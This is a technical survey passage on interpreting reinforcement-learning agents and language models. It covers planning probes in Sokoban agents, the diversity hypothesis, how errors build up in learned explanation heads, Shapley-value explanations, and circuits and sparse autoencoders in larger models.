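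The account also helped fix a fault. The agent had trained on small boards, and on larger ones its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2, a change they call *weight steering*. The network could then solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 squares, instead of 15 by 15. It also solved a 40 by 40 level with dead ends, whereas without the change it had failed at 30 by 30. When they multiplied the weights by 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop. The network's final stage accepts only boards of the original size, so on larger boards a probe had to choose the moves. The probe matched that stage's choices only 77.9 per cent of the time.

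Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and kernels. Taufeeque and colleagues still can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its whole plan.

### Variety in training

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Understanding RL Vision* that activations may become easier to explain as environments become more complicated, whereas the sceptics expect explanations to become harder. Their *diversity hypothesis* is that a network tends to develop features people can understand if, and only if, its training is varied enough. A feature here is a pattern of activations that responds to something in particular, such as a coin. A network can memorize a few levels, but when it is trained on thousands it has to recognize the objects in them.

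Hilton and colleagues developed the idea while studying CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels in which the agent runs and jumps past buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. They used integrated gradients, the method Lin and colleagues used to divide up the action gap, to trace the agent's estimate of its chances back to one hidden layer. There they found features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies. In one case, the estimate jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network mistook a curved shape in the background for a coin.

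To test the buzzsaw feature, they edited the network's weights so that later layers did not use it. The share of levels that the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while other failures hardly changed. When they instead made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.20 per cent of levels because of buzzsaws. The edited agent could therefore still detect buzzsaws in some other way, which the explanation did not cover.

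Hilton and colleagues then trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two networks for each number of levels. Two researchers judged how many of each network's eight main features made sense, and the table shows the averages of their judgments.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
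| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

One network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorized how many steps remained in each, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. This is like the robot that relies on its move count because it always starts in the same corner.

The trend is large, but the judgments were rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5 per cent of the features readable and the other 8.75 per cent. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had seen, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". Features were easy to read in only one of the network's five convolutional layers, which process the image. When the researchers tried to make the game's images more varied, another method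 of visualizing features still produced only "featureless clouds of color".

The Sokoban results fit the hypothesis, since Bush and colleagues trained their agent on 900,000 levels. But they didn't compare it with agents trained on fewer levels, so the results don't test the hypothesis.

If the hypothesis is right, a small, fixed environment is a bad place to test methods that read activations. A method might find nothing there because the network has memorized its task, but still work on a network with more varied training.

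### Larger networks

Smaller networks, however, have so far been easier to interpret. Researchers have worked out almost the whole algorithm in some one-layer transformers trained on simple arithmetic, while in large language models they have mostly explained particular behaviors. Hilton and colleagues also found their network easier to interpret after they cut its convolutional layers from twelve to five, which they thought helped more than any of their other changes. The features for objects were then in a single layer instead of being spread over several and mixed with less readable ones.

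Bush and colleagues saw something similar in a nine-layer Sokoban agent. They could read a plan from only some layers, and steering the agent required changes four times as strong as the probe's weights.

These observations are compatible with the diversity hypothesis, because the variety of an agent's training and the size of its network are separate factors. Varied training may lead a network to develop general features, while extra layers may scatter them. Developers usually increase both together, and it isn't clear which effect is stronger. Hilton and colleagues varied only the number of levels, so their experiment can't compare the two effects. They also raise the possibility that a large enough network might develop readable features even without varied training.

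People also mean different things when they call a network readable. In the small transformers, researchers could explain nearly everything the network did. In CoinRun, researchers could name some features in one layer, which is a much easier standard to meet. As networks grow, it may become easier to find some readable features and harder to explain the whole network.

### Who chose the concepts

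Sokoban suits this approach unusually well because the game takes place on a grid, the network has a position for every square, and a person can draw the plan as arrows. Bush and colleagues repeated their tests on three other Sokoban networks: one with a single layer and nine ticks, one with nine layers and a single tick, and one with 24 blocks of layers and no memory. They could read and steer plans in all three. But each network kept the eight-by-eight arrangement of positions, so the tests don't show whether plans could be read and steered without it.

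Bush and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They doubt that concepts will have their own positions in networks such as the fully connected ones that control simulated robots. For such an agent, researchers would have to probe a whole layer at once and might need non-linear probes, which can do more computation of their own than linear ones.

Bush and colleagues also had to guess what the agent keeps track of, and in another game, Mini PacMan, their first guess was wrong. The agent moves through a 13-by-13 maze, eating food and avoiding ghosts. Probes for its next step onto each square found little. After some experimentation, the researchers found that probes could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. They suspect that this only correlates with what the agent really plans, which may be a path to a particular pill or ghost. They describe these results as very preliminary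 and report no steering tests for this agent. If researchers try enough concepts, some will fit by chance or correlation, so a concept found this way especially needs a steering test.

AI systems may be able to do some of the guessing. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of language-model agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it forms internal plans. The teams had no internet access and were not told the findings of the original study by Bush and colleagues, which Chung had also worked on. On average, they recovered 8.33 of its 11 findings. They were better at finding concepts that a probe could read than at using those concepts to explain or steer the agent, and they missed the agent's search from both ends.

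This is limited evidence that people don't have to supply the concepts. The question already mentioned plans, and Bush and colleagues' paper came out before these language models, so the models may have seen it in training. Other AI research systems recovered between 6.1 and 19.2 per cent of the findings. Du and Chung attribute this partly to unsuitable probing targets chosen early on, which limited the later work. Much of the method's success therefore depends on choosing suitable targets at the start.

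### An agent without a built-in board

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a transformer can learn a search algorithm from a reward that comes only at the end of a task, so a network doesn't need to be laid out like a board to learn to search. That doesn't mean researchers can find the algorithm with a probe.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for a map and a plan inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text and had to reach a goal one move at a time. They probed the activations at the markers that follow the prompt, where the network has no separate position for each cell. The probe took these activations and one cell's coordinates and predicted whether the cell held the agent,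 the goal, a wall or open floor.

On grids of 11 by 11 cells, a non-linear probe was right 75.7 per cent of the time and a linear one 39.1 per cent. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that the model stores the map in a non-linear form, but the linear probe would have failed to reproduce most maps even if the model stored them in a simple linear form. It could only add the effect of a cell's coordinates to the effect of the activations, so if it rated one cell as more likely than another to be a wall rather than open floor in one grid, it had to do the same in every grid. The non-linear probe has about three million weights, compared with 160 for the smallest Sokoban probe, so it could do much more of the computation itself.

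The map was also imprecise. The non-linear probe usually placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions, but it often missed walls. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent would have been correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that the model often makes a sensible choice based on a poor map. This is plausible, but several moves can be correct from the same cell, so some mistakes would be correct by chance even on a meaningless map.

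Plans were harder to decode than maps. After the model had reasoned in text, a decoder predicted its next move correctly 66 per cent of the time. Before the reasoning, the decoder predicted all of the first five moves correctly in only 7.3 per cent of episodes, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The decoder's output was an ordered list of moves, a form of plan that Bush and colleagues failed to find in Sokoban. A probe that predicted the direction of movement at each square might have recovered more of the plan.

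Arghal and colleagues tried to steer the model by replacing its activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else, but this mostly failed. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the markers they had probed, didn't affect the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in all the layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model's answer. The probes could decode a rough map at the markers, but these experiments don't show that the model uses it there to choose its moves.

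## How wrong a learned explanation head can be

An explanation head outputs a forecast for every action, even if it hasn't learned the right one, and in a large problem nobody has the correct forecast to compare it with. People disagree about whether the errors are small or misleading. Algebra settles part of this disagreement by showing which training methods keep an explanation consistent with the Q-values, how far a small error can spread, and which checks would miss such an error.

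### Where the proof breaks

In the tabular proof for belief maps, Yau and colleagues multiply the map's update by the rewards and get back the Q-learning update. Their proof covers separate table entries, but the same argument works for some networks.

Suppose a formula describes each state and action with a list of numbers φ(s, a), its features, and computes both predictions as weighted sums of them:

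Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a)

H(s, a) = W φ(s, a)

Here w has one weight for each feature, and W has a row of weights for each entry of the map. Multiplying each row by the reward for its entry and adding the rows gives a single row, R·W. The map is consistent everywhere if R·W = w.

Plain gradient steps on the squared error change the weights as follows:

w ← w + α × δ × φ(s, a)

W ← W + α × Δ × φ(s, a)

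δ is the Q-value's error, r + γ × Q(s′, a\*) − Q(s, a). The list Δ has the matching error for each entry of the map, 1(s, a) + γ × H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a), and each row of W moves in proportion to its own error. If the map is consistent before the update, multiplying Δ by the rewards gives δ, so R·W and w change by the same amount and remain equal. A table is the special case in which every state and action has its own feature.

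The condition R·W = w doesn't depend on the features, so they can come from a network's hidden layers, and training can change those layers in any way. The proof still holds as long as the Q-value and the map share the same hidden layers and each has a linear output layer. Using a target network doesn't invalidate the proof if it copies the hidden layers and both output layers at the same time.

Both output layers must also learn from the same moves with the same step size. This is easy to get wrong because software often averages the squared error over all outputs instead of summing it. The updates to a map with 500 entries would then be 500 times too small.

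Finally, the starting weights must be consistent. Yau and colleagues attribute the loss of their guarantee to random starting weights, but only the hidden layers need to start at random. A developer can set both output layers to zero, or choose W at random and set w equal to R·W. Otherwise, the mismatch between R·W and w follows the same update as the Q-value, with every reward set to zero. This mismatch fades in a table but can grow when weights are shared. In the earlier example of two squares sharing one weight, it would grow by 40 per cent with each update, just as the weight did.

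The deep agents that Yau and colleagues trained don't meet these conditions. Each agent had two separate networks with random starting weights and was trained with the Adam optimizer, gradient clipping and the Huber loss. Each of these three training choices can by itself break consistency in a single update, even in a table.

When the robot first moves into the charger, with α at 0.5, the Q-value's error is 10 and the map entry's error is 1. Plain gradient steps give a Q-value of 5 and an entry of 0.5, which match because 0.5 × 10 = 5. The gradient of the Huber loss stops growing once an error exceeds 1. Clipping cuts any gradient above 1 down to 1. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent size, so on the first update every weight moves by about α. Used alone, each of these methods moves both numbers by 0.5, so the Q-value is 0.5 while the map still implies 5. In a table, this mismatch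 fades as both estimates converge, but nothing guarantees that in a network.

Separate networks cause a different problem, which no choice of optimizer would fix. Updating one state also changes the outputs for other states, by different amounts in the two networks. Suppose the networks agree at first, the updated state's Q-value has an error of 10, and α is 0.1. If the inner product of two states' gradients is 0.5 in the DQN but 0.1 in the map network, the second state's Q-value rises by 0.5, while the value that the map implies rises by only 0.1.

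### How small errors build up

A consistent map agrees with the agent's Q-values, but both may be far from the truth. To see how far, fix the policy, so that each prediction has one correct value. The one-step error is the difference between a prediction and its training target, averaged over the possible next states. A correct prediction has no one-step error, so subtracting the correct values from the learned ones gives:

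total error now = one-step error + γ × average total error one step later

Suppose no one-step error is larger than e, and let E be the largest total error anywhere. Then E ≤ e + γE, and therefore:

E ≤ e / (1 − γ)

A one-step error of 0.01 can grow to a total error of 0.1 with a discount factor of 0.9, and to 1 with a discount factor of 0.99. In a belief map, an error of 1 is as large as the entry for a state the agent is certain to visit once.

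This growth is hard to see in short episodes. The robot reaches its charger in four moves, so one-step errors of 0.01 can add up to only 0.01 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 0.034. Yau and colleagues trained their deep agents with a discount factor of 1, so only the length of the episode limits the error. Their cartpole episodes lasted up to 200 steps, so one-step errors of 0.01 could have added up to 2.

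This is the worst case, in which every one-step error has the same sign. If the errors were independent, with random signs and a typical size of 0.01, most would cancel, leaving a total error of about 0.07 at a discount factor of 0.99. But a network's errors are unlikely to be independent, because its shared weights tend to push the errors for similar states in the same direction.

Even tabular forecasts can be biased. Ruggeri and colleagues found that almost all the errors in their tabular forecasts for the taxi were underestimates. The estimates started at zero, and each horizon learned from the next shorter one, so underestimates carried over to longer horizons. The researchers calculated the probability that the episode had already ended by subtracting the other probabilities from 1, so it was too high, and they labelled it "terminated/unknown" in their charts.

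The one-step error is also hard to measure from the training loss. Suppose an action leads to the charger half the time. The correct forecast is 0.5, but each observed outcome is 0 or 1, so even that forecast has a squared error of 0.25. In a deterministic game, a developer can calculate the one-step error exactly, but only for moves the agent has tried.

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, note the same problem: this kind of learning looks for predictions that match their own targets, and nobody can observe the distance to the correct ones. Their agent first learns to predict its discounted visits to every state and action without any reward. When someone specifies a reward, the agent multiplies the predicted visits by it to get Q-values. They prove that if the average error in the visits is at most ε, relative to how often each state and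 action appears in the training data, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most:

3 × ε × largest reward / (1 − γ)

If ε is 0.01, rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the shortfall is at most 3, while the largest possible value is 100. An agent could therefore perform almost perfectly even if its forecasts were too inaccurate to explain why it chose one of two actions with similar values.

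### The right total from the wrong parts

Multiplying a map by the rewards and comparing the result with the Q-value can miss errors in the map, because different maps can imply the same Q-value. Suppose two future states each earn 10. A map with expected visits of 0.8 and 0.2 and a map with 0.3 and 0.7 both imply a Q-value of 10, although they give different predictions of where the agent is likely to go.

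The check is weak because it gives only one equation for a map that may have thousands of entries, and because it leaves out every entry with no reward, as on the nine-square grid.

For the same reason, Towers and colleagues could not recover the individual rewards by training only their sum. The squared error of a sum has the same gradient for every part, so training moves all the parts equally. When the drone flies down past the coins, the correct parts are 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81. If five separate outputs start at zero and training corrects only their sum, each ends at 3.52 / 5, or about 0.70. The total is correct, but the forecast shows five equal rewards, including one on the first move, when the drone gets nothing.

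A stronger check uses different rewards. If only the first of the two states earned 10, the two maps would give values of 8 and 3, and at most one could be right. Repeating this for every state would check the whole map, but it requires the correct values for comparison, which in a large problem have to come from simulation.

### Errors and the action gap

A preference reverses if the estimate for the chosen action is too low, the estimate for the alternative is too high, and each is off by more than half the action gap. The drone prefers flying down to flying up by only 0.26, so an error of 0.14 in each estimate is enough.

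If the estimates come from a separate map network, the explanation gives reasons for a preference the agent doesn't have. But if the agent computes its Q-values from the estimates, the drone flies up, and the explanation faithfully describes the agent's mistake.

Comparing two actions is more reliable when both soon lead to the same path. If the robot goes down from its start, it hits the wall and ends up back at the start. The error for "down" is therefore its own one-step error plus γ times the error for "up". The two errors almost cancel, so the estimated gap between the actions is wrong by at most 2e, whatever the discount factor. With one-step errors of 0.01, the estimate is off by at most 0.02, far less than the true gap of 0.73.

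The drone's two routes never rejoin. In a long task like this, the errors need not cancel, and the gap can be wrong by as much as 2e / (1 − γ), which is 2 for a one-step error (e) of 0.01 and a discount factor (γ) of 0.99. Learned forecasts therefore explain small detours better than choices between two separate plans, which are often the choices people most need explained.

Even the safer comparison is reliable only if the one-step errors are small for both actions, but an agent trains less on actions it rejects. In the Taxi example, the one-step error for driving east is about 2.07, which alone explains why the agent's gap was almost four times the correct one. Temporal policy decomposition also had its largest errors for actions that the policy rejected.

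### What a time limit leaves out

Temporal policy decomposition forecasts a fixed number of steps, H, and ignores everything later. Ruggeri and colleagues give a bound on the discounted part that it omits, if the outcome at each step is between −1 and 1:

omitted part ≤ γᴴ / (1 − γ)

With a horizon of 40 steps, the discount factor makes an enormous difference.

| Discount factor | Largest possible total | Largest omitted part at 40 steps | Steps needed to cover 99 per cent of the largest total |
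|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.15 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2.6 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 67 | 459 |

The bound assumes that the task continues and the outcome is always as large as possible. If every episode ends within 40 steps, the forecast omits nothing, so the problem may again not appear in a small game.

A time limit on an explanation can also change the apparent reason for a choice. In one state, Ruggeri and colleagues compared driving south, which the taxi preferred, with driving east. At the fifth step, the risk of running out of fuel seemed to favour south, so an explanation that ended there would have given safety as the reason. That advantage disappeared one step later, but south was still better, mainly because driving east meant a longer route and a stop for fuel.

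Towers and colleagues reduce the problem by letting each output cover several steps. When each output covers two steps, the drone's forecast for flying down becomes 0.95, 1.76 and 0.81. Forty outputs that each cover five steps reach 200 steps ahead. At a discount factor of 0.99, only about 13 per cent of the discounted value of a steady stream of rewards would come after that. The reader then learns roughly when a reward will arrive, but not the exact step.

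Temporal policy decomposition has another source of error, because it finds the outcome at each step by subtracting one learned total from the next and dividing by γʰ, where γ is the discount factor and h is the number of steps ahead. If each total may be wrong by 0.01, the difference may be wrong by 0.02. With γ = 0.9, dividing by γʰ turns this into an error of about 0.42 in a probability 29 steps ahead. The method also allows γ = 1 during learning, which would keep this error at 0.02.

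### When a faithful explanation is false

Embedded self-predictions show most clearly that an explanation can be faithful to the agent but inaccurate about the future. In the earlier example, the agent scores each action by multiplying two predictions. These are 3 and 2 for the chosen action and 1 and 1 for the alternative, so the scores differ by 5, which integrated gradients splits into 3 and 2. Suppose simulations show that the first prediction for the chosen action should have been 1. The corrected gap would be only 1, but the explanation would still split a gap of 5 into 3 and 2.

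The explanation correctly gives the reason for the agent's choice. It is *sound*, which Lin and colleagues define as accounting for the full size of the agent's preference. They also want the predictions to be accurate, because people will read them as forecasts.

It is less clear what faithfulness means for deep belief maps, because the DQN outputs only Q-values and a separate network produces the map. An entry for an unrewarded state may correspond to nothing in the DQN, so judging whether it is faithful requires examining the DQN's activations. In a table, the matching updates at least ensure that the map and the Q-values summarize the same experience in the same way.

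Even when every prediction is correct, the gap can be divided in several ways that all add up to the total. Suppose the first prediction changes from 1 to 3 and the second from 1 to 2, so their product rises by 5. If the first prediction changes before the second, it adds 2 and the second adds 3. In the reverse order, the first adds 4 and the second adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives 3 for the first and 2 for the second, the same answer as integrated gradients in this case. This average is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation fairly.

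### Shapley values, exact and learned

In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) illustrate Shapley values with a parliament of three parties that have 49, 49 and 2 seats. A vote needs a majority to pass, so any two parties can pass it together but none can alone. If the parties join a coalition in a random order, each is equally likely to provide the deciding votes, so each has a Shapley value of one third.

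For an agent, the features of a state take the place of the parties. The method starts with all features hidden, reveals them one at a time, and records how much each one changes some quantity. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders. The values add up to how much the quantity changes between hiding every feature and revealing every feature.

How wrong the explanation can be depends on which quantity the method explains. Beechey and colleagues separate three: the agent's behavior, the outcome of that behavior, and the agent's prediction of the outcome. An explanation of a prediction must be faithful to the agent, while an explanation of an outcome must accurately describe what happens when the agent acts. They argue that earlier researchers who used Shapley values often confused the three.

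*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) uses a grid of four squares to show the difference between explaining a prediction and explaining an outcome. The best move in every square is north, which is worth 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row. Someone who knows neither coordinate would predict 8.5, and learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces this to 8. The vertical coordinate therefore has a Shapley value of −0.5 in the explanation of the prediction. Its value is zero in the explanation of the outcome, because the agent goes north and earns 8 whether or not it sees the coordinate.

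Noughts and crosses gives the opposite result. A perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so its value function predicts zero in every position, and no square contributes to this prediction. But if the opponent has two marks in a row, the player has to see them to block the third. The explanation of the outcome therefore credits these two squares.

In their 2023 experiments, Beechey and colleagues calculated every Shapley value exactly. The largest game was a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states. In one position, a single square contributed far more than the others, and it was the only one that revealed where the second mine was.

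Exact calculation soon becomes impossible because the number of ways to hide features doubles with each added feature. Minesweeper's 16 squares give 65,536 combinations, and 36 features would give almost 69 billion. Each combination also requires an average over states.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces the calculation of Shapley values with neural networks. To explain outcomes, it uses three networks in sequence. The first predicts how the agent would act with some features hidden, the second predicts the reward the agent would then collect, and the third predicts the Shapley values. Errors in one network can therefore carry over to the next, much as errors in one estimate carry over to another in bootstrapping.

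The method was tested on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 53 states and eight features, small enough to calculate exact answers. Each network's mean squared error fell below 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of less than 0.1. A network that learned from another network's estimates was less accurate than one that learned from exact values. These errors are averages over all states and features, so they don't show how large the worst errors were.

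The third network's outputs don't automatically add up to the correct total, so Beechey and Şimşek share the difference equally among the features. Suppose the correct values are 0.5, 0.1 and 0, but the network outputs 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. The outputs are 0.15 short of the correct total of 0.6, so each rises by 0.05, giving 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10. If the total is correct, this adjustment can never increase the sum of the squared errors, and here it reduces it from 0.0425 to 0.035. But it also makes the second value wrong, which was correct before, and doubles the value for the third feature, which has no influence.

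Training on the largest version of Mastermind, with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, took about as many updates as training on a version with 24 features and at least 43 million states. The training losses were small, but Beechey and Şimşek point out that the losses do not measure accuracy. The third network's low loss shows only that it learned to explain the first network's estimates, which might be wrong.

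They could only check whether an example looked sensible. In one position, recent guesses had the most influence on the agent's next guess, and unused rows of the board had almost none. This is encouraging because an unused row carries no information and should get no credit, but it tests only the features whose correct value is obvious.

The method also sometimes fell behind an agent that was still learning. Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside a DQN agent in the smallest Mastermind game. With one or two explanation updates per agent update, the error rose sharply at about the time the agent's performance improved, but with 10 or 50 it stayed fairly low. The bound of e / (1 − γ) assumes a fixed policy, so it may be too optimistic while an agent is still learning.

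### Reducing and detecting errors

One remedy is to compute the Q-value from the explanation, which ensures that the parts add up to the Q-value, though individual parts can still be wrong. Touati and Ollivier's method protects against such errors better than decomposing a single reward does, because the same predicted visits have to produce good Q-values for many rewards. If an agent predicted visits of 0.3 and 0.7 to two states when the true values were 0.8 and 0.2, it would perform badly on a reward that favoured one of the states.

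Touati and Ollivier's method worked in mazes, with a simulated robot arm, and in Ms. Pac-Man played from pixels. In Ms. Pac-Man, it predicted visits only to positions on the board rather than whole screens, so a person could draw the result as a map. But the method compresses the predictions into short lists of numbers, and they found that this blurred nearby rewards while preserving long-range behavior. They designed the method to control agents and didn't test whether its predictions help people understand them.

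Another remedy is to remove a source of error, as Beechey and Şimşek did by dropping the first of their networks when explaining behavior. For each update, they picked one random state that matched the visible features and used the agent's action there. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the training time and gave results as accurate as those from exact values. The method requires a way to find matching states, which is difficult when states are continuous and stored experience covers only a few of them.

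Simulation is the most direct test of accuracy. Lin and colleagues used it to test their self-predictions, and it quickly reveals large errors. In 25 simulated episodes, an event with a probability of 0.8 will occur about 20 times, give or take two, so a forecast of 0.3 would be obviously wrong. Checking a small action gap takes many more episodes. If total reward typically varies by 5 points from one episode to the next, a developer needs 5,000 episodes for each action to measure the gap to within about 0.1.

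Simulation alone also can't show why a forecast differs from what happens. The agent may have a mistaken expectation that the explanation correctly describes, or the explanation may be wrong about the agent. A developer can tell these apart more easily if the agent uses the forecast to choose its actions, because changing the forecast should then change the choice.

When simulation takes too much computation, a developer can train several explanation heads from different starting weights and check where they disagree. Ruggeri and colleagues note that researchers already use such *ensembles* to predict an agent's next state, although errors still accumulate over long simulations. Disagreement is a useful warning that some heads are wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because all the heads would underestimate the same probabilities if they started at zero and had too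 little training.

Ruggeri and colleagues suggest adding *conformal prediction*, which uses past errors to set a margin around new forecasts. A developer compares forecasts with outcomes in a set of test cases and chooses a margin wide enough to cover, for example, 90 per cent of the errors. New outcomes will fall within the margin about 90 per cent of the time, provided they come from the same mix of situations. That rate is an average over all cases, so if most test cases involve actions that the agent chose, the margin could be far too narrow for actions it rejected.

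## Whether findings from small networks hold in large language models

Large language models have billions of adjustable weights, or *parameters*, far more than most of the networks that researchers have explained in detail. A finding from a small network can carry over to a large one in different ways. The large network may contain the same mechanism, the research method may still work but reveal something different, or only the general idea may hold. Sometimes no comparison is possible because small networks can't do the task at all.

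### One algorithm at several sizes

A *circuit* is a small part of a network that is enough to perform a particular task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits for four tasks in Pythia, a family of language models that share their training data but differ in size. They extracted circuits from models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, repeatedly during training on 300 billion *tokens*, the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

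In the task they studied most closely, the model is given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The researchers estimated how much corrupting each connection in the network would change the answer. They then searched sets of important connections, up to 5 per cent of the total, and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

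In the model with 160 million parameters, the circuit has three steps. One group of attention heads detects that "John" appears twice. A second group uses this to direct attention away from "John". In the last step, some heads copy "Mary" to the output while others lower the probability of the repeated name.

Tigges and colleagues found that these heads generally accounted for more than 50 per cent of the effect at each step, and more than 70 per cent at the last step, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But the heads responsible changed during training, even within one model. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started copying names after 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion, and other heads took its place. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, and they used a type of head for detecting repeated names that the 160-million-parameter model didn't.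 A description of the small model's algorithm would therefore apply to the larger models only if it didn't specify which heads carry out each step.

All four tasks were easy enough for small models to solve, and all the models came from one family. Tigges and colleagues think trends may well differ on harder tasks, which models can solve with a wider range of algorithms.

Later work suggests that even easy tasks may not have a single circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the sentence or making it passive. Circuits found on one variant often failed on another in the same model. For the task with John and Mary, all three models tested had pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit worked on the other. If the circuit depends on the phrasing, finding the same circuit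 in two models using only one kind of sentence is weaker evidence that they solve the task in the same way.

Comparisons between model families are less encouraging than the Pythia results. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) finds that circuits for tasks with several parts differ between architectures, even among models with about a billion parameters each. If the same is true at 70 billion parameters, researchers would have to analyze each company's model separately. The paper suggests looking for regularities shared across a class of models instead of reusing particular circuits.

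*What, Where, and How* (2026) distinguishes whether models have circuits for the same concepts from where those circuits are and how they build up, which may explain some of the disagreement. Both code models it compared had circuits for the same concepts, but the circuits were in different layers and built up differently from layer to layer. With only two models, the study can't determine whether the architecture, the training data or the random starting weights caused the difference.

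### A circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D. A model can fail to identify the correct answer, or identify it but fail to find its letter. The table shows accuracy when the researchers scored the model's choice of letter and when they scored its choice of answer text, where guessing would give 25 per cent.

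| Parameters | Choice of letter | Choice of text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had learned some of the answers to multiple-choice questions but couldn't match them to the right letters, so it had no working circuit for this step. Lieberum and colleagues suspect this is because such questions are rare in training data, not because the step is inherently hard.

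A transformer's output depends on the sum of its components' contributions, so researchers can calculate each component's direct effect. In Chinchilla, only 45 components accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive effect on the correct letter. They were 32 of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 13 of its 80 *MLPs*, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time. Lieberum and colleagues then ran the model on one question but replaced these 45 components' activations with those from another question. The model mostly output the letter that was correct for the other question.

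The most interesting of these were the "correct letter" heads, which attend to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output. Each head determines where to attend by comparing a vector from the end of the prompt with a vector from each label. Lieberum and colleagues could compress these vectors to three dimensions without reducing performance. They guessed that these dimensions represented an item's place in a list, such as "second item".

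The heads in Chinchilla apparently combine general information about order with something specific to the letters A to D. Changing the punctuation between options or removing the introduction to the question made no significant difference. But when random capital letters replaced A to D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance they should have. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed not to contribute at all.

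The research method worked on a model hundreds of times larger than the ones it was developed on, and it found the components that mattered. It was harder to establish what those components represented. The three-dimensional account was accurate on ordinary questions but partly failed on altered ones, much as the compressed networks of Friedman and colleagues did on new arrangements of brackets.

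### Sparse autoencoders

Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover these directions. It approximates an activation x as a weighted sum of learned directions d:

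x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalizes large weights z, so most of the weights are zero for any one input. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a direction and try to name it.

Researchers first applied sparse autoencoders to small transformers, finding features for DNA sequences and legal language, and soon applied them to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. So the method can be run on large models, but nobody knows the true features of a large model, which makes it difficult to tell whether the autoencoder has found them.

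Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a toy problem in which they knew the true features. They generated artificial activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. They measured how well each autoencoder reproduced the activations by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always giving the average.

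When all the features were equally common, one of the four types recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three had an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none, and one of them found 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real models, all four types had an explained variance of 0.71. The best recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones.

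Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on two real models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. For comparison, they trained restricted versions in which some components were random and could change only a little or not at all. Both kinds of autoencoder scored nearly the same on standard tests.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
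| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability of features, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

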